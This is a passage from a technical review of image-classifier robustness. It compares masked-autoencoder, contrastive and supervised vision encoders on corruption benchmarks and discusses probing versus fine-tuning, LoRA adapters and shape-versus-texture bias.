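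MultiMAE extends MAE to three kinds of picture: the photograph, a depth map that gives the distance of each point, and a segmentation map that marks which object each point belongs to. During pretraining, the encoder receives 98 patches, a sixth of the total across all three, and separate decoders reconstruct the rest. At test time, the encoder receives only the photograph. MultiMAE's mCE is 2.5 points lower than MAE's at the same clean accuracy, so predicting the layout of a scene and the objects in it may improve robustness. However, existing networks produced the depth and segmentation maps, and the segmentation network had learned from human annotations, so this gain is not evidence for training without labels.

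MAE's weakness is also specific to corruptions such as noise and blur. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for standard classifiers, the MAE encoder in *MultiMAE* scored 35.1% and DeiT scored 24.2%. MAE also scored higher on drawings and other artistic renditions of objects (49.3% against 43.5%).

### Why the supervised baselines differ

The supervised ViT-Base trained by He and colleagues has an mCE of 45.8, while the one in *MultiMAE* has 49.7. The *MultiMAE* model is DeiT, a standard set of published weights with 81.8% clean accuracy. He and colleagues trained their own network to 82.3%, using batches of 4,096 images, a strong penalty on large weights and averaging of the weights during training. They developed this recipe to keep larger networks stable, but it also improved ViT-Base. They didn't test which of these choices affects ImageNet-C results.

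Differences in testing may add to the gap. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an mCE of 48.5 for the DeiT baseline, and *SupMAE* reports 47.4 for the official weights. If all three papers used the same weights, the remaining differences must come from the test procedure, such as image resizing and cropping. The next table lists the ViT-Base results.

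| Source | MAE pretraining | MAE clean accuracy | MAE mCE | Supervised clean accuracy | Supervised mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1,600 epochs | 83.6% | 51.7 | 82.3% | 45.8 |
| *MultiMAE* | 1,600 epochs | 83.3% | 51.6 | 81.8% | 49.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | 300 epochs | 82.9% | 52.3 | 81.8% | 48.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 800 epochs | 83.3% | 51.2 | – | – |
| *SupMAE* | – | – | – | 81.8% | 47.4 |

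Four groups obtained figures between 51.2 and 52.3 for MAE, although the length of pretraining varied more than fivefold. All four figures are worse than every supervised figure in the table. At the Base size, then, MAE followed by fine-tuning is more sensitive to corruption than training with labels alone, despite its higher clean accuracy. Within a single study, the deficit is about 2 points or about 6, depending on the baseline.

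It is much less certain that DINO and MoCo v3 improve on supervised training. They beat DeiT by 4.2 and 3.5 points respectively, but as with ResNets, most of this advantage disappears against a better-trained supervised network. Against the one trained by He and colleagues, DINO would lead by 0.3 points and MoCo v3 would trail by 0.4. This comparison combines results from two papers, but their MAE results agree so closely that it is probably fair to within a point or two.

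The choice of baseline also affects the comparison on other robustness tests. On artistic renditions, MAE leads DeiT by nearly 6 points in *MultiMAE* but trails the supervised network by 1.1 points in He and colleagues' results. MAE beats the baseline in both papers only on ImageNet-A.

There is less evidence for the larger model sizes. The table has repeated measurements only for ViT-Base, so the reversal at ViT-Huge depends on a single set of experiments.

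### Hiding frequencies instead of patches

Xie and colleagues proposed masked frequency modeling (MFM), which hides part of an image's Fourier spectrum instead of patches. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole image to changes from one pixel to the next. Each pattern has a complex coefficient that gives its strength and position.

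Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 inside a circle around the lowest frequencies and 0 outside it. The program can then produce two versions of an image $x$:

$$x_{\text{low}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot M\big), \qquad x_{\text{high}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the spectrum back into a picture. The low-frequency version looks like a heavily blurred photograph, and the high-frequency version like an outline drawing. At the default radius of 16, the circle contains about 800 of the 50,176 coefficients in each color channel of a 224 × 224 image.

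For each image, the program picks one of the two versions at random and gives it to the encoder. A single linear layer turns the encoder's output into a picture, and the loss compares its spectrum with the original one over the set $\Omega$ of frequencies that the program removed:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(u,v) \in \Omega} \big|\hat{F}(u,v) - F(u,v)\big|$$

Here $F(u,v)$ is the true coefficient and $\hat{F}(u,v)$ is the predicted one. After fine-tuning, ViT-Base reached 82.4% when pretrained on only low frequencies, 82.3% on only high frequencies and 83.1% on a random choice between them, compared with 76.5% when pretrained to copy unfiltered images.

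Xie and colleagues compared this with three traditional restoration tasks, using the same loss. The encoder has to recover an image that has been shrunk and enlarged again (super-resolution), blurred with Gaussian blur (deblurring), or corrupted with Gaussian noise (denoising). All the self-supervised models were pretrained for 300 epochs and then fine-tuned on clean ImageNet. ResNet-50 can't run MAE, so its patch-masking method is SimMIM.

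| Pretraining task | ViT-Base clean accuracy | ViT-Base mCE | ResNet-50 clean accuracy | ResNet-50 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised from scratch) | 81.8% | 48.5 | 78.1% | 77.0 |
| Patch masking (MAE or SimMIM) | 82.9% | 52.3 | 77.7% | 77.0 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4% | 46.3 | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Deblurring | 81.7% | 49.2 | 78.0% | 74.8 |
| Denoising | 82.7% | 47.8 | 77.5% | 78.0 |
| Frequency masking (MFM) | 83.1% | 47.5 | 78.5% | 74.2 |

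For ViT-Base, all four alternatives have a lower mCE than MAE's patch masking, by 3.1 to 6.0 points. Denoising and MFM are within 0.2 points of MAE's clean accuracy, so these two comparisons are well matched. Longer pretraining would not have closed the gap, since He and colleagues' MAE had an mCE of 51.7 after 1,600 epochs. Training a model to restore images therefore does not in itself harm robustness. Removing whole patches, or showing the model only a quarter of each image, seems to be worse for it.

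The advantage over supervised training is smaller. Compared with the supervised ViT-Base, MFM is better by one point of mCE, deblurring is worse, and super-resolution is better by 2.2 points, but super-resolution would do worse than He and colleagues' supervised network. For ResNet-50, super-resolution and MFM improve on supervised training by about 3 points at similar clean accuracy.

These tasks also resemble some of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is one of them, shrinking and enlarging an image is much like pixelation, and the low-frequency images in MFM are blurred. Xie and colleagues report only the average over all corruptions, so the gains could be concentrated on the corruptions that resemble the tasks.

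This familiarity with noise helped surprisingly little. Denoising lowered ViT-Base's mCE by only 0.7 points compared with supervised training, and it raised ResNet-50's by 1.0. During pretraining, the encoder must learn to remove the noise because the linear layer after it is too simple to remove much. But fine-tuning on clean images doesn't reward that ability, so the encoder may lose it.

*PixMIM* (2023) leaves the patches in place and filters high frequencies out of the pixels the model has to predict. This improved MAE and two related methods on ImageNet-C and three other altered versions of ImageNet, by wider margins than on clean images. It also made the models rely less on texture. Along with MFF's lower mCE, these results are evidence that training MAE to predict exact pixel detail contributes to its sensitivity to corruptions.

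### Adding labels to MAE

*SupMAE* keeps MAE's patch masking and adds a classification task to the pretraining. A small classifier averages the features of the visible patches and predicts the image's label. The total loss adds a small share of the classifier's loss to MAE's usual pixel loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pixels}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The rationale is that filling in patches teaches an encoder how neighboring parts fit together but doesn't require it to summarize the whole image, as predicting a label does. After 400 epochs of this pretraining and the usual 100 of fine-tuning, a ViT-Base reached 83.6% on clean images, the same as He and colleagues' MAE after 1,600 epochs. Its mCE was 48.1, versus 51.7 for MAE.

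This comparison may not directly measure what labels add, even though clean accuracy is equal, because the MAE figures are identical to He and colleagues' and presumably come from their paper. *SupMAE*'s own tests seem to give lower errors, since DeiT scored 47.4 in them and 49.7 in *MultiMAE*. Using DeiT as a common reference gives a more cautious estimate. SupMAE is 0.7 points worse than DeiT, while MAE is 1.9 points worse than DeiT in *MultiMAE* and 3.8 points worse than the supervised baseline in Xie and colleagues' tests. By this estimate, labels would lower mCE by between 1 and 3 points.

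SupMAE uses labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning. It is 1.8 points more accurate than DeiT on clean images, but its mCE is slightly higher. Patch masking thus appears to cause some sensitivity to corruptions that labels don't fully remove. DINO and MoCo v3 avoid this problem without using labels during pretraining.

### Newer tests, and MAE's trouble with noise

Papers from 2025 and 2026 add little to the comparison with supervised training. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses wavelets to separate an image into coarse and fine detail. The paper averages 100 minus the mCE with accuracies on three other test sets, and its method scores 43.9, which is 2.1 points above MAE and 1.7 above MFM. The implied averages for MAE and MFM match those calculated from the results in their original papers, so they don't appear to be new measurements. The average can also rise without a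 gain on ImageNet-C.

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, describe a fine-tuned MAE ViT-Base as strongly robust. They tested it on 50 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 89.8% under the mildest Gaussian blur to 80.8% under the strongest. When they removed 90% of the patches that contributed most to the network's decision, it still classified 60.8% of the images correctly. One would expect this tolerance of missing patches from an encoder pretrained on a quarter of each image.

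They also compared each image's average patch features before and after blurring. At the strongest blur, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.92 for images the network still classified correctly and 0.29 for those it got wrong. The errors therefore coincide with large shifts in the features rather than small shifts across a class boundary.

On ImageNet-C, Shrivastava and colleagues report accuracy above 75% for many corruptions, including all the weather types, defocus and motion blur, and JPEG compression. He and colleagues' mCE for the same kind of encoder implies a lower average of roughly 59%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of classes and from excluding noise, which reduced accuracy more steeply. The test didn't include a label-trained network, so the results can't establish that MAE made the encoder more robust.

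*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) also finds that MAE copes badly with noise. Added noise cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned MAE ViT-Base from 76.7% to 39.3%, a relative loss of 49%. A ViT-Base pretrained with CLIP, which matches images with text from the web, and then trained on ImageNet labels fell from 84.0% to 64.0%, a relative loss of 24%. Another CLIP encoder, without the ImageNet training, lost 36%. These models differ in clean accuracy, pretraining data and use of labels, so the pretraining objective may not be responsible for the gap. With different constants for rescaling pixel values, the CLIP model trained on ImageNet labels scored between 59.8% and 69.3% on noisy images. MAE stayed between 38.0% and 41.1% with all three sets of constants, so a poor choice of scaling doesn't explain its low score.

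## Does freezing or fine-tuning the encoder change the ranking?

MAE's ViT-Huge looks very robust after fine-tuning, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 33.8. But Oquab and colleagues measured an mCE of 61.4 when they froze the encoder and trained only a linear probe on labels, which makes the same model look fragile. DINO's score changes less between the two settings.

| Encoder | How labels were added | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
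|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | Linear probe | 76.6% | 61.4 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | Fine-tuning | 86.9% | 33.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | Linear probe | – | 56.6 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuning | 83.1% | 45.5 |

The DINO rows use different patch sizes. The frozen encoder is a ViT-B/8, which divides a 224 × 224 image into 784 patches, and the fine-tuned encoder is a ViT-B/16, which divides it into 196. Smaller patches usually raise accuracy, so the table probably understates how much fine-tuning helps DINO.

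DINO leads with probes and MAE leads after fine-tuning, but the comparison is between a ViT-Base and a ViT-Huge, which has about seven times as many weights. In *MultiMAE*, DINO is still ahead after fine-tuning when both encoders are ViT-Base. The table is therefore good evidence that the protocol changes how robust an encoder looks, but not that it reverses the order of DINO and MAE at equal size.

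### How much of the gain is clean accuracy?

Fine-tuning raises MAE's clean accuracy by 10 points, which would lower its error on corrupted images even if the encoder were no more robust. The probe's score of 61.4 is probably an mCE, in which case the probe classifies about 52% of corrupted images correctly and the fine-tuned network about 73%. Higher clean accuracy explains about 7 of those 22 points if corruption removes a fixed share of accuracy, or 10 if it removes a fixed number of points. The rest comes from the fine-tuned network losing a smaller share of its clean accuracy, 16% compared with about 33% for the probe. If 61.4 were a raw error rate, the probe would lose about half.

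MAE's clean accuracy under a probe is low partly because the probe reads features from the encoder's last layers, which help predict pixels during pretraining. These layers do more of that prediction when the decoder is shallow. In experiments by He and colleagues with a ViT-Large, probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5% when the decoder grew from one block to eight, while accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed (84.8% and 84.9%). Fine-tuning can adapt the last layers to recognizing objects, and updating only half of the encoder's last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%.

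The smaller drop in accuracy under corruption may occur because fine-tuning makes the features more stable, or because its augmentations prepare the network for the test. He and colleagues fine-tuned with RandAugment, mixup and CutMix. Oquab and colleagues trained their probes with only random crops, which is normal, since He and colleagues found that strong regularization generally harms a probe. Fine-tuning MAE with only crops and testing it on ImageNet-C would separate the two causes.

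### The argument that fine-tuning distorts features

There is a well-known argument that fine-tuning should make things worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study a simplified linear network $f(x) = v^\top B x$, in which the matrix $B$ is the encoder and the vector $v$ is the classifier on top, called the head. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the squared error is $\lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

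$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient doesn't change the encoder's output $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes how the encoder responds to inputs like the training data, but not to other inputs. Because the head has to fit the changed features, it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, the pretrained encoder computes $x_1 + x_2$, and the head multiplies this by $v$. In all the training data, $x_2 = 0$. Training a probe gives $v = 2$, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ in very small steps increases both $v$ and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ until their product is 2, which happens at about $v = 1.25$ and a weight of 1.60. The encoder's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the network computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. This fits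 the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's error on shifted data becomes vanishingly small compared with the fine-tuned network's. This holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train the probe first and start fine-tuning from its head. With $v = 2$ at the start, the error is already zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged.

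They then tested real networks on ten kinds of shifted data, such as sketches and satellite images from other continents, but not on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Average accuracy, original data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On a set of animal photographs, the features moved as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar kinds of animal slightly more than those of unfamiliar kinds (0.0188 against 0.0167), and starting fine-tuning from the probe's head made both shifts more than ten times smaller.

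### Why MAE doesn't fit the argument

MAE and DINO both do better on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning, which conflicts with the findings of Kumar and colleagues. The same conflict appears on three test sets that all the experiments share: the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, artistic renditions, and sketches. So it doesn't seem to arise only because noise and blur are a different kind of shift from those Kumar and colleagues studied. Each cell gives accuracy with a probe and then after fine-tuning.

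| Test set | MAE, ViT-H/14 | DINO, ViT-B/8 and ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.6%, 86.9% | –, 83.1% | 79.7%, 81.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.2%, 68.2% | 23.9%, 35.5% | 45.7%, 27.8% |
| Renditions | 34.4%, 64.4% | 37.0%, 48.1% | 70.6%, 52.4% |
| Sketches | 21.9%, 49.6% | 25.5%, 35.4% | 46.4%, 40.5% |

Fine-tuning lowers CLIP's score on renditions by 18 points and raises MAE's by 30. The type of shift is the same for both, so the difference must come from the encoders or the fine-tuning recipes.

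A possible explanation is that the theory assumes good pretrained features, meaning that a linear head on them is nearly right for both the original and the shifted data. CLIP comes close to meeting this assumption, since fine-tuning adds only 2 points to its clean accuracy, compared with 10 for MAE. Kumar and colleagues checked the assumption with a weaker encoder, MoCo v1, which is about 10% less accurate on ImageNet. On shifted animal photographs, fine-tuning reached 71% and the linear probe 66%, so fine-tuning did better, as it did with MAE. CLIP was also trained on web images, which include many drawings, while MAE and DINO were trained only on ImageNet photographs and so had fewer features useful for drawings to lose during fine-tuning.

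I would expect the augmentations to matter too, in other words, the recipe as well as the encoder.

RandAugment makes the training images more varied, so fewer test images fall outside the range that fine-tuning covers. This could explain why DINO also gains, even though its features suit a linear classifier better than MAE's do. DINOv2 would be a better test, because fine-tuning adds only 2 points to the clean accuracy of its largest encoder, but Oquab and colleagues report no ImageNet-C score for the fine-tuned version.

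### Fine-tuned ResNets

Fine-tuning reduces the accuracy drop of every ResNet encoder and changes the ranking. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* repeats its gamma and shuffling tests after 10 epochs of fine-tuning on each of the five small datasets. The table shows the share of clean accuracy lost, averaged over the five datasets.

| ResNet-50 | Optimizer for fine-tuning | Average drop, frozen | Average drop, fine-tuned |
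|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | SGD | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| MoCo v2 | SGD | 35.7% | 21.5% |
| SimSiam | SGD | 34.4% | 21.6% |
| SimCLR v2 | SGD | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| SwAV | AdamW | 34.5% | 22.8% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | AdamW | 36.0% | 23.7% |
| BYOL | AdamW | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Barlow Twins | AdamW | 34.7% | 28.7% |

With fine-tuning, Barlow Twins goes from one of the smallest accuracy drops to the largest, larger than the supervised network's. The optimizer might be responsible, since Zhong and colleagues chose one of two for each network to keep clean accuracies comparable. The four networks fine-tuned with SGD are easier to compare, and among them all three self-supervised encoders still lose less accuracy than the supervised one.

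Fine-tuning can also change the ranking by clean accuracy. On the car dataset, the supervised network scores 26.8% and MoCo v2 scores 13.8% when both are frozen, but after fine-tuning they score 75.1% and 85.7%, respectively.

These drops probably measure how well an encoder adapts to corrupted images when it has labeled examples of them, rather than how well it resists unexpected corruption. Zhong and colleagues applied each corruption in the same fixed way to a whole dataset, which suggests that they also fine-tuned the networks on corrupted images. After fine-tuning, the supervised network was about as accurate on brightened CIFAR-10 images as on clean ones (96.8% and 96.7%), which fits this reading.

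### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise between freezing and fine-tuning. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} PQ$$

$P$ has only $r$ columns and $Q$ only $r$ rows, so they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. The
factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train DINOv3 encoders to mark altered pixels in photographs. With $r = 32$, the ViT-Large version trained 9.1 million weights, including a small decoder, compared with about 309 million for full fine-tuning.

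They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are altered with the share of altered pixels that the model marks. The last three columns give the share of the clean score lost at the strongest level of each corruption.

| Encoder and method | Clean F1 | Lost to noise | Lost to blur | Lost to JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, LoRA, $r = 32$ | 0.787 | 4.5% | 67.9% | 26.1% |
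| ViT-S, LoRA, $r = 64$ | 0.803 | 4.1% | 63.4% | 25.5% |
| ViT-S, full fine-tuning | 0.704 | 3.6% | 77.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B, LoRA, $r = 32$ | 0.840 | 6.2% | 67.9% | 21.7% |
| ViT-B, LoRA, $r = 64$ | 0.863 | 5.6% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| ViT-B, full fine-tuning | 0.815 | 5.3% | 67.7% | 22.8% |
| ViT-L, LoRA, $r = 32$ | 0.907 | 1.7% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| ViT-L, LoRA, $r = 64$ | 0.908 | 2.3% | 60.8% | 11.4% |
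| ViT-L, full fine-tuning | 0.882 | 1.6% | 63.4% | 12.5% |

Full fine-tuning scored worse than LoRA on clean images at every model size, so its lower scores on corrupted images don't by themselves show that it is less robust. Yu and colleagues conclude that LoRA models degrade more gracefully. Losses as a share of the clean score support this for JPEG compression, but for noise full fine-tuning loses slightly less at all three sizes. The results for blur are mixed. At ViT-Large, the gap between the two LoRA settings is almost as large as the gap between the better one and full fine-tuning.

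The deficit on clean images may also reflect the training settings. Yu and colleagues report a single learning rate for all their models, and a rate that suits LoRA's small correction can be too high for updating every pretrained weight. When they trained on only 5,123 images, full fine-tuning of ViT-Base became unstable and its average F1 fell to 0.110, compared with 0.613 for LoRA with $r = 64$. Finding forgeries also differs from recognizing objects, because blur erases the edges that the model has to find.

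In tests on medical images, keeping most of the pretrained weights fixed sometimes made models more robust than full fine-tuning did, and sometimes less. *MoPET* (2026) compares several ways of adapting pretrained encoders on MedMNIST-C, a collection of corrupted medical images. LoRA was among the most robust methods overall, and full fine-tuning was in the middle. But AdaptFormer, which like LoRA trains only small added modules, had the largest median drop, at 19.3 points. With DINOv3, AdaptFormer lost 29.9 points and full fine-tuning lost only 4.5, the smallest loss of any combination of method and encoder.

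### Which protocol answers which question

A linear probe is the better test of what the encoder learned in pretraining, because training on labels doesn't change the encoder. But a probe trained on clean images can fail on noisy ones for two reasons. Either the features no longer contain enough information to identify the object, or they have shifted so that the probe misclassifies them. Training a second probe on corrupted images would help distinguish these cases, since its success would show that the features still contain the information.

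Fine-tuning tests how a classifier will behave once someone has adapted it for use, so the effects of the augmentations and the extra training belong in the measurement. A frozen score of 61.4 is little guide to how a network will perform if nobody plans to freeze it. The fine-tuned score, however, is irrelevant to a company that runs one frozen encoder for many tasks.

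## Do contrastive and masked models rely on shape, texture or fine detail?

A linear probe can use only the information that pretraining left in an encoder's features. One encoder may recognize a cat by its outline and another by its fur, and corruption can destroy one cue while sparing the other. Researchers often say that contrastive encoders rely on shape and masked encoders rely on texture and fine detail. The evidence for this is fairly good on attention and high-frequency noise, but weaker on shape and texture themselves, because different tests of the same kind of network give different results.

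### Four ways to measure the biases

The best-known test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A style-transfer program makes them from ordinary pictures. The standard set has about 1,200 images in 16 categories. If a model names the shape's category $n_s$ times and the texture's category $n_t$ times, then

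$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

All other answers are ignored. A model below 50% is texture-biased, and people are far above 50%.

Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs redrawn in painting styles. The objects keep their layout but lose their natural texture, so a classifier that depends on texture should do badly on these images.

Fourier analysis looks at the features instead of the answers. The 196 patches of a ViT-B/16 form a 14 × 14 grid. A program treats each feature as a small picture on that grid, computes its spectrum and compares the amplitude $A$ at the highest and lowest frequencies:

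$$\Delta = \log A(f_{\text{high}}) - \log A(f_{\text{low}})$$

A larger $\Delta$ means that the features change more between neighboring patches. This is only indirect evidence about fine detail, because the finest pattern that a grid of 16-pixel patches can represent repeats every 32 pixels, whereas sensor noise changes from one pixel to the next.

The fourth test alters a photograph's pixels by adding random noise limited to a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Repeating this for each band shows which noise frequencies reduce a model's accuracy most.

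### Global and local attention

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared two ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, one with MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM. They began with self-attention. Let $\pi(k|q)$ be the share of patch $q$'s attention that goes to patch $k$, and let $p_q$ and $p_k$ be the positions of the two patches. The average attention distance over $N$ patches is

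$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k} \pi(k|q)\,\lVert p_q - p_k \rVert$$

MoCo v3 attends over much longer distances than SimMIM, especially in its later layers. DINO and a transformer version of SimCLR resemble MoCo v3 in this respect, while the masked methods MAE and BEiT resemble SimMIM.

MoCo v3's later layers also have nearly identical attention maps for every patch. A patch of background and a patch of the object both attend to the object's outline. To measure this, Park and colleagues used the normalized mutual information between the patch that attends and the patch that receives attention:

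$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q;k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the entropy, assuming every attending patch is equally likely. The result is 0 if all patches attend to the same places and 1 if each patch attends only to itself. MoCo v3 scores far lower than SimMIM in the later layers, although a few attention heads in MoCo v3's third layer score close to 1.

Because the maps are so similar, a late layer of MoCo v3 adds almost the same vector to every patch. The patches of one image stay close together, while the averages of different images move apart. This makes the images easier for a linear classifier to separate, which helps explain why MoCo v3 does so well with a linear probe. SimMIM's layers move each patch in its own direction, which preserves local differences but doesn't separate whole images as well.

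An experiment supports this explanation. When Park and colleagues limited each patch's attention in MoCo to a window around it, probe accuracy fell and accuracy after fine-tuning rose, so MoCo behaved more like a masked model.

### Low and high frequencies

In the Fourier analysis, MoCo v3's features had much weaker high frequencies than SimMIM's. With linear probes on Stylized ImageNet, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a label-trained transformer did, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

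In the noise test, Park and colleagues used frequency bands $0.1\pi$ wide, where $\pi$ is the highest frequency an image can contain, with brightness alternating from pixel to pixel. SimMIM lost considerably more accuracy than MoCo v3 under high-frequency noise. The larger loss is more convincing because SimMIM's probe is less accurate on clean images and so has less accuracy to lose. This is the most direct evidence that a masked encoder depends on fine detail.

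It is less clear that masking is the cause. Augmentation could be responsible, as it could be for DINO's lead over MAE on ImageNet-C, because MoCo v3 trains on blurred views, which lack high frequencies, while masked encoders usually train without blur. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since contrastive learning compares whole images and masked modeling predicts individual patches. But they didn't test this explanation by training MoCo v3 without blur. Blur seems less likely to explain why the attention maps of all patches are alike, so the attention results are probably better evidence about the objective.

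Fine-tuning with labels narrows these gaps. MoCo v3 still relied more on shape than SimMIM and was more robust to high-frequency noise, but its lead was much smaller than with probes. SimMIM's later layers also began to attend more uniformly, like those of supervised transformers. Resetting the first few blocks before fine-tuning harmed SimMIM much more than MoCo v3, while resetting the last few generally harmed MoCo v3 more, though Park and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

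### MAE's decoder and a combined loss

SimMIM's decoder has only one layer, so the encoder's last layers do much of the reconstruction. Probes on each layer show this. SimMIM's features separate the classes better than MoCo v3's in the early layers, but MoCo v3 overtakes SimMIM in later layers, and SimMIM's accuracy falls near the end. SimMIM's last four layers also weaken high frequencies.

MAE uses a separate decoder to reconstruct masked patches. Its later encoder layers, apart from the last, don't weaken high frequencies, while its decoder emphasizes low frequencies and produces blurry predictions. Users keep only the encoder, which is richer in high frequencies. MAE may therefore be at least as sensitive to fine noise as SimMIM, but this is an inference, because the band-noise comparison covers SimMIM and MoCo v3, not MAE.

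Global and local attention can coexist in one encoder. Park and colleagues trained transformers on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the early layers resembled SimMIM's, with varied attention maps and strong high frequencies, while the later layers resembled MoCo's, with uniform attention maps and weak high frequencies. Combined training beat either method alone on ImageNet, both with probes and after fine-tuning. It also did better on iNaturalist 2018, a set of plant and animal photographs, and on ADE20K, where a model labels every pixel and is scored on overlap with the correct regions.

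| Weight of the contrastive loss | iNaturalist accuracy | ADE20K overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimMIM) | 62.1% | 35.4 |
| 0.2 (combined) | 68.8% | 42.2 |
| 1 (MoCo) | 66.2% | 39.7 |

All of these results are on clean images. They show that an encoder learns different things from the two losses, but not that an encoder trained with both resists noise.

### Most contrastive ResNets prefer texture

Earlier results for ResNets seem to contradict the finding that contrastive models rely on shape. In the 2020 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, most contrastive ResNets were about as texture-biased as ordinary supervised networks. The three SimCLR models were less biased, with 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions matching the texture, but so was Inception-V3, a supervised convolutional network, at 60.7%.

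Some of the contradiction comes from wording. Park and colleagues found that MoCo v3 relied on shape *more than a supervised transformer did*, but a network can rely on shape more than a supervised one and still choose texture most of the time. SimCLR did both in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, which tested ResNet-50s trained on several tasks. The Exemplar method in the table, an early relative of contrastive learning, matches random crops of one image, many of them in gray.

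| ResNet-50 | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
| Rotation prediction | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Supervised, SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |

SimCLR's shape bias is 15 points higher than the ordinary supervised network's, but that of a supervised network trained with the same augmentations is even higher. Exemplar also matches views of the same image. It uses crops and graying but not SimCLR's color changes and blur, and it is the most texture-biased network in the table. So matching views isn't enough to make a network prefer shape, which fits Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's conclusion that augmentation matters more than the objective.

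They also measured how each augmentation affects the shape bias of a supervised ResNet-50, which was 19.5% with ordinary random crops. Blur raised it to 25.2%, color changes to 25.8% and Gaussian noise to 30.7%. Replacing random crops with central crops raised it to 28.4%. A random crop often cuts through an object, which makes its outline a less reliable cue than its surface. Combining color changes, blur and noise with crops that kept at least 64% of the image gave a shape bias of 48.7%. Applying the changes to more images and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points compared with the original network.

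SimMIM's preference for texture may come from the same lack of color changes and blur, since masked encoders usually train with little more than random crops. Park and colleagues' comparison with a supervised transformer doesn't rule this out, because they didn't use the same augmentations for both models.

A network that prefers texture can still encode shape in its features. When Hermann and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of a supervised ResNet-50, these identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%. The network's own classifier evidently used little of this shape information.

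### Doubts about cue-conflict images

The table above also shows a weakness of the shape-bias score. SimCLR chose the shape only 3.8 points more often than the supervised network but chose the texture 18.8 points less often, so most of its gain in shape bias came from recognizing fewer textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same weakness with two hypothetical models. One gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right and the other gets 80% and 20%, yet both have a shape bias of 80%.

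They also found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognize. In a study with 88 people, agreement was 0.29 on the texture and 0.73 on the shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Convolutional networks choosing freely among all their categories named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. Evaluators normally restrict the choice to the test's categories, which raises these figures to 20% and 30% but can credit a model with an answer it wouldn't have given otherwise.

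Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 images, half showing shape with little texture and half showing texture with little shape. They score each cue by the rank $r_i$ of the correct category among all the model's predictions:

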